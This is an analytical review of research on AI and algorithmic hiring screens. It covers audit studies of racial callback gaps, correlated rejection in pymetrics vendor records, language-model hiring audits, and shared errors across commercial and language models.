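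Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* that a firm-wide average can hide differences between jobs within the firm. They sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 advertisements in 2016 and 2017. The callback gap between white and Black men was 5.1 percentage points in management jobs but only 1.7 in office and administrative support. Kline and colleagues, by contrast, found that job titles explained little once they accounted for the firm. Both findings may be right, since Kline and colleagues sampled only entry-level jobs with accessible application sites, and those jobs differ less from one another. The graduate study averaged fewer than two advertisements per firm across 4,969 firms, so it can't show much about any single firm.

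### Many applications per firm, one per applicant

Kline and colleagues sent each employer as many as 1,000 applications, which let them estimate how individual firms behave. Measuring correlated rejection requires comparing the same applicant's results at several firms, but almost every applicant in their experiment has a result from only one.

The racial gap in callbacks at each employer doesn't show whether employers reject the same people. Suppose two employers each receive applications from the same 100 Black and 100 white applicants, and each calls back 25 from each group. An audit would find no racial gap at either firm, whether they call back the same people or entirely different people. But 75% of applicants would get no callback from either firm in the first case, compared with 50% in the second.

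Conversely, a racial gap can harm applicants without producing a measurable excess of universal rejections. If ten employers independently applied this experiment's average rejection rates, 74.9% for white names and 77.0% for Black names, all ten would reject 5.6% of white-named applicants and 7.3% of Black-named ones. Black-named applicants would be nearly a third more likely to be rejected everywhere. But across both groups, the share rejected everywhere would be 6.44%, against an independence baseline of 6.39%. No realistic sample could distinguish those two rates.

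The experiment also bypassed assessments, one stage at which a shared vendor might do harm. When an employer required a personality test or other assessment, Kline and colleagues randomized the answers but made sure the applicant passed. If ten of the firms had bought the same test and it wrongly failed certain people, none of the fictitious applicants would have been among them. The researchers also left out firms whose application sites their method could not handle, and dropped some later when the sites added new technical barriers. A game-based assessment like those pymetrics sold would have been hard to get past.

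The researchers did test whether firms with the same website host had similar racial gaps. Outside companies hosted the hiring websites of 83 of the 108 firms. The standard deviation of the gap was 0.6 points between hosts and 1.9 between firms, and the researchers concluded that the platforms matter little. They attribute 0.1% of the variation to platforms, which looks like a misplaced decimal point, since their standard deviations imply about 10%, still a small share. But two firms with the same host can reject the same individuals without having similar racial gaps, and the company that hosts a website may not supply the model that scores the applicants.

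Standardised screening may even narrow group gaps while making individual rejections more correlated. In Kline and colleagues' data, racial gaps were smaller at firms that called applicants back from fewer phone numbers, perhaps because central rules left less to individual recruiters. Braun and colleagues randomly added credentials, such as a sales internship, to some résumés. Two of these credentials narrowed the gap for applicants other than white men by about four points in jobs where employers can rely on verifiable criteria, but made no difference in jobs that depend more on subjective judgement. A rule that every employer applies in the same way leaves less room for prejudice but also rejects the same people each time, an effect that neither team tested.

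### The search for correlated rejection in audit data

Bommasani and colleagues tried to recover rows from the Kline data. No two applications to one firm had the same name, but names recurred at different firms. The researchers therefore treated applications as coming from one applicant if they matched on 11 variables: first name, last name, race, gender, whether the person was over 40, whether they had an associate degree, three kinds of club membership and two kinds of pronoun listing. Home addresses could differ. They compared how often these reconstructed applicants were rejected everywhere with the independence baseline. The table gives some of their results.

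| Applications sent | Reconstructed applicants | Expected to be rejected everywhere | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 12 | 279 | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| 17 | 417 | 0.9% | 0.5% |

The observed rates fall on both sides of the baseline. A chi-squared test, which adds up the mismatches between observed and expected counts, covered all the group sizes at once. It gave a statistic of 20.05 and a p-value of 0.69. If employers decided independently, a mismatch at least this large would occur about 69% of the time.

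The expected rates appear to be the overall rejection rate of about 76% raised to the power of the number of applications, which ignores differences in strictness between firms. This would normally be a poor baseline, because callback rates varied a great deal from firm to firm. It introduces little error here because the experimenters assigned names at random, so no reconstructed applicant was likely to have applied mostly to strict firms.

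There were also enough data to detect correlated rejection. About 3,900 of the reconstructed applicants sent nine or more applications. According to the published counts, 71 of them were rejected everywhere they applied, and the baseline also predicts 71. The beta-binomial model with an intraclass correlation of 0.25 would have predicted more than 800. The reconstructed applicants' results were therefore close to independent across firms.

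Bommasani and colleagues take this match as support for the baseline. They also use it to suggest that the excess in the pymetrics records may come from centralised assessment.

### Why the audit data had to match the baseline

One problem is that the audit's applicants were equally appealing. Another is that the applications treated as one reconstructed applicant have very little in common from one firm to the next. This objection is an inference from the two papers' methods and does not appear in either paper.

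Kline and colleagues drew the rest of each application at random, including a high school near the advertised job, two or three past jobs with nearby employers, and a résumé template. The matching uses age only as over or under 40. A 23-year-old with restaurant experience in Ohio and a 38-year-old with a shop job in Texas could therefore count as the same applicant if they shared a name and the few other matched traits, even with different schools and résumé layouts.

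Employers can agree about an applicant only on the basis of traits that stay the same across applications. In this audit, those were the name and a few matched traits, and Kline and colleagues measured how much they mattered. A Black name lowered the callback rate by 2.1 percentage points. An associate degree had no detectable effect, and clubs and pronouns changed the rate by about 1.4 points at most. Within each race and sex, they found no detectable difference between first names.

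These effects are enough to estimate the highest correlation the reanalysis was likely to find. Half of the applicants had a callback rate about 2.05 points lower than the other half, which gives a variance between applicants of 0.25 × 0.0205², or about 0.0001. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a 24% callback rate is 0.24 × 0.76, or about 0.18. The intraclass correlation is the ratio of these variances, about 0.0006. Including the other matched traits raises it to roughly 0.0007. With ten applications per applicant, a correlation that small raises the share of applicants rejected everywhere by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

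If all 108 firms had used one identical model that wrongly rejected every résumé with a two-column layout, a real applicant with such a résumé would have been turned down by all of them. In the experiment, the layout changed at random between applications, so a reconstructed applicant would have had two columns at some firms and one column at others. The rejections would have been spread across the reconstructed applicants as if the firms had decided separately, and the chi-squared test would not have detected the shared error. It would also have missed an error about a particular school or former employer for the same reason.

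The reanalysis rules out the possibility that many of the firms shared a strong aversion to particular full names, or to a combination such as a political club and listed pronouns, because the same reconstructed applicants would then have been rejected repeatedly. But it doesn't test whether employers make the same mistakes about the parts of a résumé that recruiters and models mostly judge.

The contrast is also weak evidence that centralised assessment caused the excess in the vendor's records. Bommasani and colleagues note that the audit recorded callbacks for entry-level jobs in the United States, at rates of 23–25%, while the vendor's records contain a model's recommendations for jobs up to director level around the world, at rates of about 50%. They reasonably argue that the difference in rates cannot explain the contrast, because the baseline adjusts for it. But the pymetrics applicants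 were real people whose stored game results followed them from one application to the next, while the audit's fictitious applicants had largely new résumés each time. That alone could produce an excess in the vendor's records and none in the audit, whoever did the screening. A fair comparison would need an audit in which each fictitious applicant keeps the same résumé at every employer.

### Paired audits of language models

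Researchers can also send the paired profiles to a language model instead of an employer. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) took 6,007 real US postings for entry-level jobs, matched to the kinds of firm in the Kline study. For each posting they built four pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender, differing only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. They told 14 models from eight developers, released between May 2023 and April 2026, to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. They set each model to return its most likely answer. After dropping incomplete records, they had 24,024 pairs for each model.

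GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, and only these pairs contribute to the measured gap. The white-named candidate won 953 of them and the Black-named candidate 443, which is a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs in favour of white names. Gao and colleagues write that this exceeds the gap among real employers, which they put at 1.6 points. But Kline and colleagues report an average of 2.1 points, so the model's gap was about the same as that of real employers.

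No later model significantly favoured white names. Nine of the other thirteen significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.01 points, and four had no significant gap. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the largest gap. Gao and colleagues also compared men with women, using 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models, and most of the later models favoured women. The table gives results for some of the models they tested in both comparisons.

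| Model | White rate minus Black rate (points) | Male rate minus female rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models. The older generation consists of one model, so the evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the individual gaps. They suggest, but did not test, that the reversal comes from changes in post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after its initial learning from text. Their prompt was also much simpler than those in commercial tools, where an employer's own criteria guide the model. With different instructions, the gaps might change size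 or direction.

When employers screen independently, one firm's bias in favour of a group may offset another's bias against it, as Kline and colleagues found with gender. Employers that all delegate the decision to one model will tend to have the same gap in the same direction, so the disadvantaged group will have no better employer among them to apply to.

Audits of this kind cost little to repeat, which helps if a vendor keeps updating its model. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, propose automating the whole process. Language models write neutral résumés, some suited to the job and some not, then produce variants that each add one signal of sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. A ranking model turns each résumé and job description into a list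 of numbers and orders the candidates by how close the two lists are. In a demonstration with 5 jobs, 100 base candidates and 10 versions of each, every variant stayed within tolerance on scores and on who made the shortlist. Measures of how far candidates moved in the ranking, and of the ranking's overall quality, gave borderline results. One of these came from the neutral version, which carried no signal, so a borderline flag at this sample size may be noise.

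Including unsuitable candidates is useful because the researchers then know which rejections are mistakes. But they tested only one ranking model, so their results can't show whether a second system would make the same mistakes about the same candidates.

Gao and colleagues had 14 models judge the same 48,048 combinations of candidate and posting, so their data, unlike the employer experiment's, has complete rows. They report the gaps for each model but not how often the models rejected the same candidate. Anyone with the raw answers could count the candidates that all 14 rejected and compare the total with the independence baseline. An excess would still need interpreting, since some profiles presumably fitted their postings better than others, and 14 models answering the same blunt question are not equivalent to 14 employers.

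## Evidence from one vendor's records

Gao and colleagues had 14 models judge the same invented candidates, so their results include every model's decision on every candidate. Comparable records rarely exist for real applicants, because each employer keeps only its own decisions. A vendor that screens for many employers has decisions from many of them. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of one such vendor, pymetrics, and their 2026 paper is the first to follow real applicants from one employer's deployed screening model to another's.

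The analysis covers 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people sent to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Each application has a date, a score and an anonymous applicant ID that is the same across employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could have confidential information removed during a 30-day review but could not change or block the findings.

About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion, and 55% were North American accounts. More than half of the applicants gave no country, 16% gave the United States, and 7% gave India. The most common city was London. The jobs ran from entry level to director. The largest category was warehouse and other manual work, with 13% of applications.

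Bommasani and colleagues counted positions rather than employers, so someone who applied for four jobs at one bank counts the same as someone who applied to four companies. Their rate of systemic rejection is therefore not quite the rate of rejection by every employer. The 1,746 positions used only 555 models, so one person could be screened by the same model twice at one company. This seems to have been uncommon, since applicants averaged 1.24 applications and a random sample of them were screened by an average of 1.23 different models.

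### From gameplay to a recommendation

The 12 core games capture thousands of data points about how a person plays, according to BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), an outside audit of the platform. Each model is trained on employees chosen by the client and turns those data into a score. With the cutoff at 0.5, the models rejected 41.8% of applicants on average.

Pymetrics reused game results for 330 days, so if someone applied to a bank in March and a retailer in October, both companies' models would score the same results, each with its own weights. If the employees the two companies had chosen played in similar ways, the weights would be similar, and the applicant would tend to pass both or fail both.

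The records end at the recommendation, so they don't show whom employers interviewed or hired. Bommasani and colleagues applied the 0.5 cutoff to every position, as pymetrics advised, but some clients may have used the scores differently. The 2025 audit in pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* describes the 50th percentile as a default that clients can change. A client that interviewed only the "highly recommended" would have rejected many more people than the records suggest.

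### Rejection at every position

The models rejected 10% of people who applied to four positions from all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten from all ten. The observed share of people rejected from every position exceeded the independence baseline at every number of applications. A chi-squared test of the whole pattern gave a statistic of 18,481 (p < 0.001), compared with 20.05 for the Kline data. Chance is very unlikely to explain the excess, but the statistic does not measure its size, because it also grows with the number of people, and more than half a million had applied at least twice.

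If every position had rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, 3.1% of people with exactly four applications would have been rejected from all four (0.418⁴). That is about 1,100 of the 35,712 people in this group. The observed rate was 10%, or about 3,600 people.

Of the 3.4 million applicants, 84% applied to a single pymetrics position and so contribute nothing to this comparison. Among the other 534,180, about seven in ten applied to exactly two. Fewer than 2% of all applicants applied to four or more. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the widely reported 4% is about 21 people. With so few people, the figure could be anywhere from roughly 2.6% to 6.1% by chance alone. If rejections were independent, the expected number would be less than one, so the excess at ten is real, but its size is uncertain.

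Shared models cannot explain much of the excess. Although 42 models served more than one company, Bommasani and colleagues found that very few people had applied to two companies through the same model. In Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026), Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, describes a monoculture "in which every algorithm is identical," but that applies to only a small part of these data. Most of the excess must come from different models giving the same person the same result.

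One reason for that agreement is that game results were reused, so a single poor performance counted in every application for the next eleven months. Similar training methods and people's tendency to apply for similar jobs could also contribute. The study does not separate these causes.

Real differences in suitability would also make the models agree. Bommasani and colleagues could not measure those differences or check how well the models predicted performance, so they cannot say how many of the 3,600 were wrongful rejections. Sarah Bana suggested, as HR Dive reported, that an employer could regularly let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare, which would show how many capable people the model turns away.

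### A rough estimate of the correlation

The study's rounded, published rates are enough for a rough estimate of the intraclass correlation. The calculation below does not appear in the study. It assumes a rejection rate of 41.8% at every position and the beta-binomial model, in which each applicant has a personal chance of passing.

A correlation just under 0.23 reproduces the 10% at four applications. At that value α + β is 3.435, and β, the part that belongs to rejection, is 0.418 × 3.435 = 1.436. The chance of four rejections is then

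(1.436/3.435) × (2.436/4.435) × (3.436/5.435) × (4.436/6.435) ≈ 0.10

Six more fractions of the same kind bring the prediction for ten applications to about 2.5%, or 13 of 522 people. The records have about 21, or 4%. The difference could be chance, though 2.5% is just below the range that chance would easily explain. It could also arise because people who get a job stop applying, which would leave those who apply ten times weaker on average than those who apply four times. Matching the observed 4% would take a correlation of nearly 0.29.

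The estimate depends heavily on the rejection rate, and 41.8% may be too low. It appears to be an average over positions that gives small and large positions equal weight. Among applicants who stated their race, the four largest groups had pass rates between 52.5% and 58.3%. The table shows how the estimate changes if the true rejection rate is higher.

| Assumed rejection rate | Fail four of four if independent | Correlation that gives 10% at four | Predicted to fail ten of ten |
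|---|---|---|---|
| 41.8% | 3.1% | 0.23 | 2.5% |
| 45% | 4.1% | 0.17 | 1.9% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 0.10 | 1.2% |

Even at 50% there is a clear excess of about 1,300 people at four applications. But the correlation could be less than half of 0.23, so anyone who uses 0.23 to plan a study should try lower values too. The correlation also doesn't measure how many of the matching decisions were mistakes.

### The same people scored for every job

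Some people may be rejected everywhere only because they apply for the wrong jobs. Researchers ordinarily can't check this, because they don't know how an employer would have treated someone who never applied. But a pymetrics model always gives the same data the same score, so it can be used to score people who never applied for that job. Bommasani and colleagues drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with each of 495 models. They got results for only 939 of the applicants because the vendor had changed its systems over the years.

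The least successful of the 939 applicants passed 52 of the 495 models, or about 11%, so no one in the sample failed every model.

Passing a model for investment analysts in London is of little use to a warehouse worker in Ohio, so the researchers built each person a narrower set of models for plausible jobs. If a man had applied only to one insurer, his set also included every model that had scored anyone else who applied there. The average set held 145 models, whereas people had been scored by an average of 1.23. The researchers then picked models at random from each person's set, varied how many they picked, and recorded how often people failed all of them.

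The share of applicants rejected by every model first dropped below 0.1% at 25 models, whereas 10 would have been enough if the rejections were independent. Since 0.1% of the 939 applicants is about one person, the figure of 25 depends on a handful of the weakest applicants and could easily have been a few models higher or lower in another sample.

Few people could follow the advice this seems to imply. Of the 3.4 million applicants, 19 applied to 20 or more pymetrics positions. Fuller and colleagues surveyed out-of-work and underemployed people, who had sent an average of 25 applications across all employers in five years. The least successful applicant in the sample had a pass rate of 11%. At that rate, ten applications to randomly chosen models would all fail about a third of the time, and even 25 would all fail about 6% of the time.

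The simulation is also a check on the rough estimate above. With a correlation of 0.23, the beta-binomial model predicts that the rate would fall below 0.1% at 58 applications, more than twice the simulated 25. The model assumes that a few people have almost no chance anywhere, but none of the 939 were like that. At ten applications, however, the real rate was higher than the model predicts. Real applicants probably chose jobs that were more alike than the researchers' random picks, and hiring models for similar jobs would agree more often.

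### Adverse impact, position by position

Bommasani and colleagues also tested for adverse impact, which occurs when a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 0.525 / 0.583 = 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion.

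US guidance, however, is to assess each job separately. When the researchers did this, they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. Hundreds of tests at the usual 5% level will produce many flukes, so they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of flukes among the positive results to 5%.

| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent there | Recommendations lost |
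|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% | 647 |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% | 1,519 |

The last column gives how many more recommendations each group would have received if the models had recommended its applicants at the same rate as those of the most selected group. The Asian total is larger than the Black total because Asian applicants sent about five times as many applications. Without the correction for multiple tests, 136 positions (17.6%) would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants.

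Summaries of the study often misreport the 26% figure. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives it as the share of Black applicants who applied to such positions, but it is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to those positions. The share of applicants is 30.70%.

Within these records, the disparities rarely accumulated for any one person. The 82 positions drew 39,986 applications from 36,921 Black applicants, so at least 33,800 of those people applied to only one of the positions. The disparities could accumulate much more over a working life and across vendors, but these data can't show whether they do, because 84% of people appear in them only once.

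About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups, so the researchers expect that they undercounted racial disparities. They also applied a US standard to hiring around the world. Bana pointed out to Smith that earlier research had included overseas jobs that US law may not cover, and this study includes such jobs too. Even for a US job, adverse impact can prompt an investigation but does not prove that the employer broke the law.

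### How a pooled figure hides it

Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants apply for a warehouse job, and another 1,000 of each apply for a finance job. The warehouse model passes 70% of the Black applicants and 50% of the white applicants. The finance model passes 40% of the Black applicants and 60% of the white applicants. When the two jobs are pooled, each group has a pass rate of 55% and the impact ratio is 1.0, even though the ratio for Black applicants in finance is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67.

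Stanford HAI explains the result with an example of this kind, and Bana told Smith that it was roughly what the researchers had found. But outright reversals appear to have been rare. Only 4 positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, far too few to balance the 82 that showed it against Black applicants. Milder reversals would not show up in these counts and may have contributed to the result.

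Dilution probably matters more. If nine of ten equally popular positions pass 55% of both Black and white applicants, and the tenth passes 30% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the pooled rates are 52.5% and 55.5%, a ratio of 0.95. In the vendor's records, a quarter of Black applicants' submissions went to positions with adverse impact, but the other three quarters were enough to keep the overall ratio at 0.90.

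The researchers do not know what caused the disparities. The models did not receive applicants' names or résumés, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Bana told Smith she was only guessing, but suggested that some behaviour in the games acts as a stand-in for race. Her example was risk-taking in the balloon game, which may differ in people who have known poverty. The models also learned from clients' existing staff, who may not have been diverse.

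### What the vendor has said

New York City requires yearly bias audits of some hiring tools, so the vendor's own fairness results are on record. BABL AI's 2023 audit covered applications from 2022, the last year of the study, at employers with a presence in the city. Pooled across positions, the selection rate was 50.7% for Black applicants and 55.4% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.915. BABL AI reviewed testing that pymetrics had done itself, and passed the platform.

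In the 2025 audit, which covered 2024, Black applicants had the highest selection rate of any large group, at 59.0%. pymetrics told applicants that these results show its assessments "are fair." The models, the clients or the mix of applicants must have changed since 2022. But these rates are also pooled, and the example of the ten positions shows that a good pooled ratio proves little about each job.

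Harver, another maker of hiring assessments, described pymetrics as "the leader in unbiased soft skills assessments" when it bought the company in August 2022. Harver appears not to have replied publicly to the findings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, wrote that Harver did not respond to a request for comment. The data agreement allowed the vendor to begin fixing any problem before publication and to have its efforts described in the paper, but the paper describes none.

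### Games, résumés and language models

Bommasani and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other kinds of screening. Résumé screening resembles the games in that the same document goes to many employers. But applicants can quickly rewrite a résumé, whereas pymetrics applicants had to keep the same results for 330 days. A language model that reads résumés also starts from the same general training for every customer, while pymetrics trained a separate model for each client's role. The correlation among résumé screeners could therefore be higher or lower than 0.23, and we can't tell which from these records.

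Outsiders will find it hard to extend the analysis. The researchers' access to the data ended on December 31, 2025, and their agreement required them to delete it within 24 hours. Bommasani and colleagues have published their code, but it is of little use without the records. One informative test would compare pairs of applications that used the same game results with pairs more than 330 days apart, for which the applicant had to play the games again. If the excess shrank sharply after a replay, much of it would come from one-off results, such as those from a bad day. If it barely changed, it would more likely come from stable traits, which the models might be judging well or badly.

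## Evidence that separately built models reject the same people

The pymetrics records show agreement among models that one vendor built by one method from one set of games. An applicant who did badly with those models might do better with an employer that buys from a rival vendor. Researchers have tested this possibility indirectly by giving the same cases to models from different companies and counting how often all of them fail.

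Researchers can count the errors that models share only if they know the right answer in each case. Otherwise, they can measure how often the models agree, but the models may all be right when they do. Few résumé datasets include a trustworthy measure of suitability, so the strongest evidence of shared error comes from other tasks.

### Sharing training data or a foundation model

Bommasani and colleagues defined outcome homogenization in a 2022 paper, where they also proposed the component-sharing hypothesis. It predicts that decision-makers' systems will fail the same people more often if they share components, such as training data or a foundation model. They tested this with their ratio of observed to expected systemic failures.

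The first experiments tested the effect of shared training data, using public records of German loans and US census answers. Three models trained on the census data predicted whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. In one version of the experiment, all three were trained on the same people, and in the other, each was trained on its own random sample of the same size.

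Models with shared training data generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate data. Their error rates were almost identical, so checking the accuracy of a single model would not have revealed the difference. The pattern had exceptions, and the gap closed as the samples grew, because two large samples from one pool hardly differ. The excess in shared failures was larger for individuals than for racial groups, whose ratios stayed near 1, so a comparison by race would have missed most of it.

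These are shared errors, because the records contain the true answers. But the three models each predicted something different about the same person, whereas rival hiring tools all try to answer much the same question. The experiment supports the mechanism but does not show how large the effect would be in hiring.

Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They trained some from scratch on these photographs alone and built others by adapting CLIP, a foundation model for images. They adapted CLIP either by linear probing, which leaves it unchanged and trains a small classifier on its output, or by fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model. They hypothesized that outcomes would be most homogeneous with probing and least homogeneous with training from scratch. Instead, the models trained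 from scratch had the most homogeneous outcomes, followed by probing and then fine-tuning. The researchers guess that the models trained from scratch all picked up quirks of one photo collection, and that CLIP's much broader training protected the others.

Text experiments with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, matched the prediction more closely. Probing again gave the most homogeneous outcomes. A method that changes less than 0.1% of the model's parameters gave about the same result as full fine-tuning, so the number of parameters two systems share doesn't reliably predict how similar their failures will be. A vendor that sends résumés to an unmodified language model is closer to probing, and one that retrains the model on its own data is closer to fine-tuning. This analogy is loose because both experiments used far smaller models than vendors can buy today.

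### Rival commercial systems

Toups and colleagues moved from researcher-trained models to commercial systems. They used an existing audit of three tasks: judging the sentiment of a text, naming the emotion in a photographed face and recognising spoken commands. The audit had tested three competing systems for each task every year from 2020 to 2022, using eleven datasets in total. The sellers included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu.

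The table gives four of the eleven datasets. The third column multiplies the three error rates to get the independence baseline.

| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in faces (AFNET) | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 3.2% | 17.8% |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Sentiment (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
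| Sentiment (YELP) | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

The observed rate at which all three systems were wrong exceeded the baseline on every dataset. It was often about half the error rate of the most accurate system, meaning that when that system got a case wrong, there was roughly an even chance that both rivals did too.

Improving individual systems did little to reduce the errors they all shared. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system gained a net 303 correct answers on the WAIMAI reviews. It corrected its answers on 78 reviews that both rivals also got wrong, but it started getting another 78 such reviews wrong, so the number that all three got wrong didn't change. Across all the improvements in the audit, only about 10% of a system's corrections were on cases that both rivals got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected.

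In the skin-lesion data, the two machine-learning models' rate of joint errors was 8.2 percentage points above the baseline for patients with the darkest skin tones and 1.5 points below it for those with the lightest. The dermatologists' joint errors did not differ significantly by skin tone.

Biopsies confirmed the diagnoses in the skin data, so the models' errors there were real. The labels for facial emotion are more open to dispute. The cause of the overlap is harder to establish. In the skin data, the two models' joint results matched the baseline almost exactly on images that both dermatologists read correctly, and the excess appeared on images that both misread, so difficulty explains part of it. But in the emotion data, all three systems failed even on some faces that most human annotators labelled the same way. Toups and colleagues could not test whether shared data or components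 were responsible because the sellers disclose so little about their products.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on HELM and 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the two collections of multiple-choice results that Jo and colleagues later used. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

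When two models on HELM both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Wrong answers matched more often than chance would predict for every pair of models on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

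Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs of models agreed most. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, coming from the same company added only about 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on about 60% of their joint errors, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate agreed on about 74%.

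Models sold under different brand names can also be nearly identical. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. Competing employers that relied on different models from this pair would have added almost no variety to the market.

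These are shared errors, because each question has a marked answer, but the percentages don't apply to hiring because they depend on there being several wrong options. A decision to pass or reject an applicant has only one wrong option, so two tools that are both wrong about someone always agree. The measure leaves out the important figure for applicants, which is how often both tools are wrong about the same person.

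### Twenty models and sixty résumés

Kim and colleagues also studied hiring directly by having 20 models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rate 60 real résumés against each of 30 job postings, on a scale from 1 to 10. The résumés and postings covered IT, web development, and consulting and finance. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand and subtracted their rating from each model's. These differences had a correlation of about 0.65 between models from different companies. The correlation was not significantly different for models from the same company.

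That is weaker evidence of shared error than it looks, because the calculation would produce a high correlation even if the models shared no errors. If a human rater scores one résumé two points too low, every model will seem to overrate it by two points. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models' and all the mistakes were unrelated, the differences between the models' ratings and the human ratings would still have a correlation of 0.5, because each difference contains the same human mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that human ratings are subjective. Castleman and colleagues think they are a poor standard altogether, since recruiters also make invalid and biased decisions.

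Kim and colleagues next simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers ranked applicants with a mixture of the 20 models, about 20% got none. The beta-binomial model gives the same 20% when the intraclass correlation is about 0.28.

Results were fairly similar whether the simulated employers drew their models at random, all chose models from one developer, or each took a recent model from a different developer. Exclusion was much worse when all employers used one model, because the same 75% of applicants then got no interviews. A mixture of models removes most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but leaves far more than would occur by chance.

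Some of these shared rejections may be justified, because the pool mixed applicants from three fields and a web developer may deserve a low place on every list for a finance job. Kim and colleagues accept that some exclusion may be appropriate when a résumé is a definite poor fit, but they did not estimate how much of the 20% consisted of such résumés.

In a further simulation, 60 applicants competed for jobs at 30 firms that could each hire one person. The researchers used stable matching, which assigns people to jobs so that no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. They had hand ratings for half of the applicants and firms, and in that subset the best-rated applicants had their lowest chance of finding a job when all firms used the same model. Firms did best when each used a recent model from a different developer. These models agree with one another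 more than randomly chosen ones do, so accuracy apparently mattered more than variety.

Applicants who found jobs, by contrast, got ones they ranked higher when all firms used the same model, because a favoured applicant receives several offers and can choose among them. But applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to be hired if all firms used one model, compared with about seven times as likely if firms chose at random.

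### Résumés with a known better candidate

Castleman and colleagues built pairs of résumés in which one candidate has one, two or three extra qualifications, so they needed no human ratings to identify the better candidate. Nine models could pick either candidate or decline to choose. With three extra qualifications, several models picked the better candidate 98% or 99% of the time. With only one, Claude Sonnet 4 did so 87% or 93% of the time, depending on which model had written the résumés, and Llama 3.3 70B did so 44% or 50% of the time. For the median model, 93% of the errors were refusals to choose, which would presumably do less harm than a rejection if a recruiter then read both résumés.

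This design can reveal shared errors in hiring, and some occurred. When the extra qualification appeared only in the summary at the top of the résumé, errors that at least half of the models made accounted for 21% of all errors, compared with 9% when it appeared in the body. The 21% figure is based on only 28 pairs.

Even when researchers construct a test to have a right answer, that answer can be doubtful. In one example, the candidate meant to be better had a computer science degree and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models declined to choose between them, which Castleman and colleagues count as an error. But the qualification they had added read "BS/MS/PhD in a technical field or equivalent practical experience", so a tie could be reasonable if both candidates appeared to have enough practical experience.

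Castleman and colleagues also report how often pairs of models agreed in their errors. When models could decline to choose, agreement was below chance, which they put at one third. When models had to pick someone, agreement was above 75% among the strongest three, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They say they used Kim and colleagues' measure, which is how often two models agree when both are wrong, but their numbers can't come from that measure. With only two candidates, two wrong models that had to choose must both have picked the weaker one, so the rate would be 100%. When models could decline, most errors were refusals to choose, so two wrong models should usually have agreed then too.

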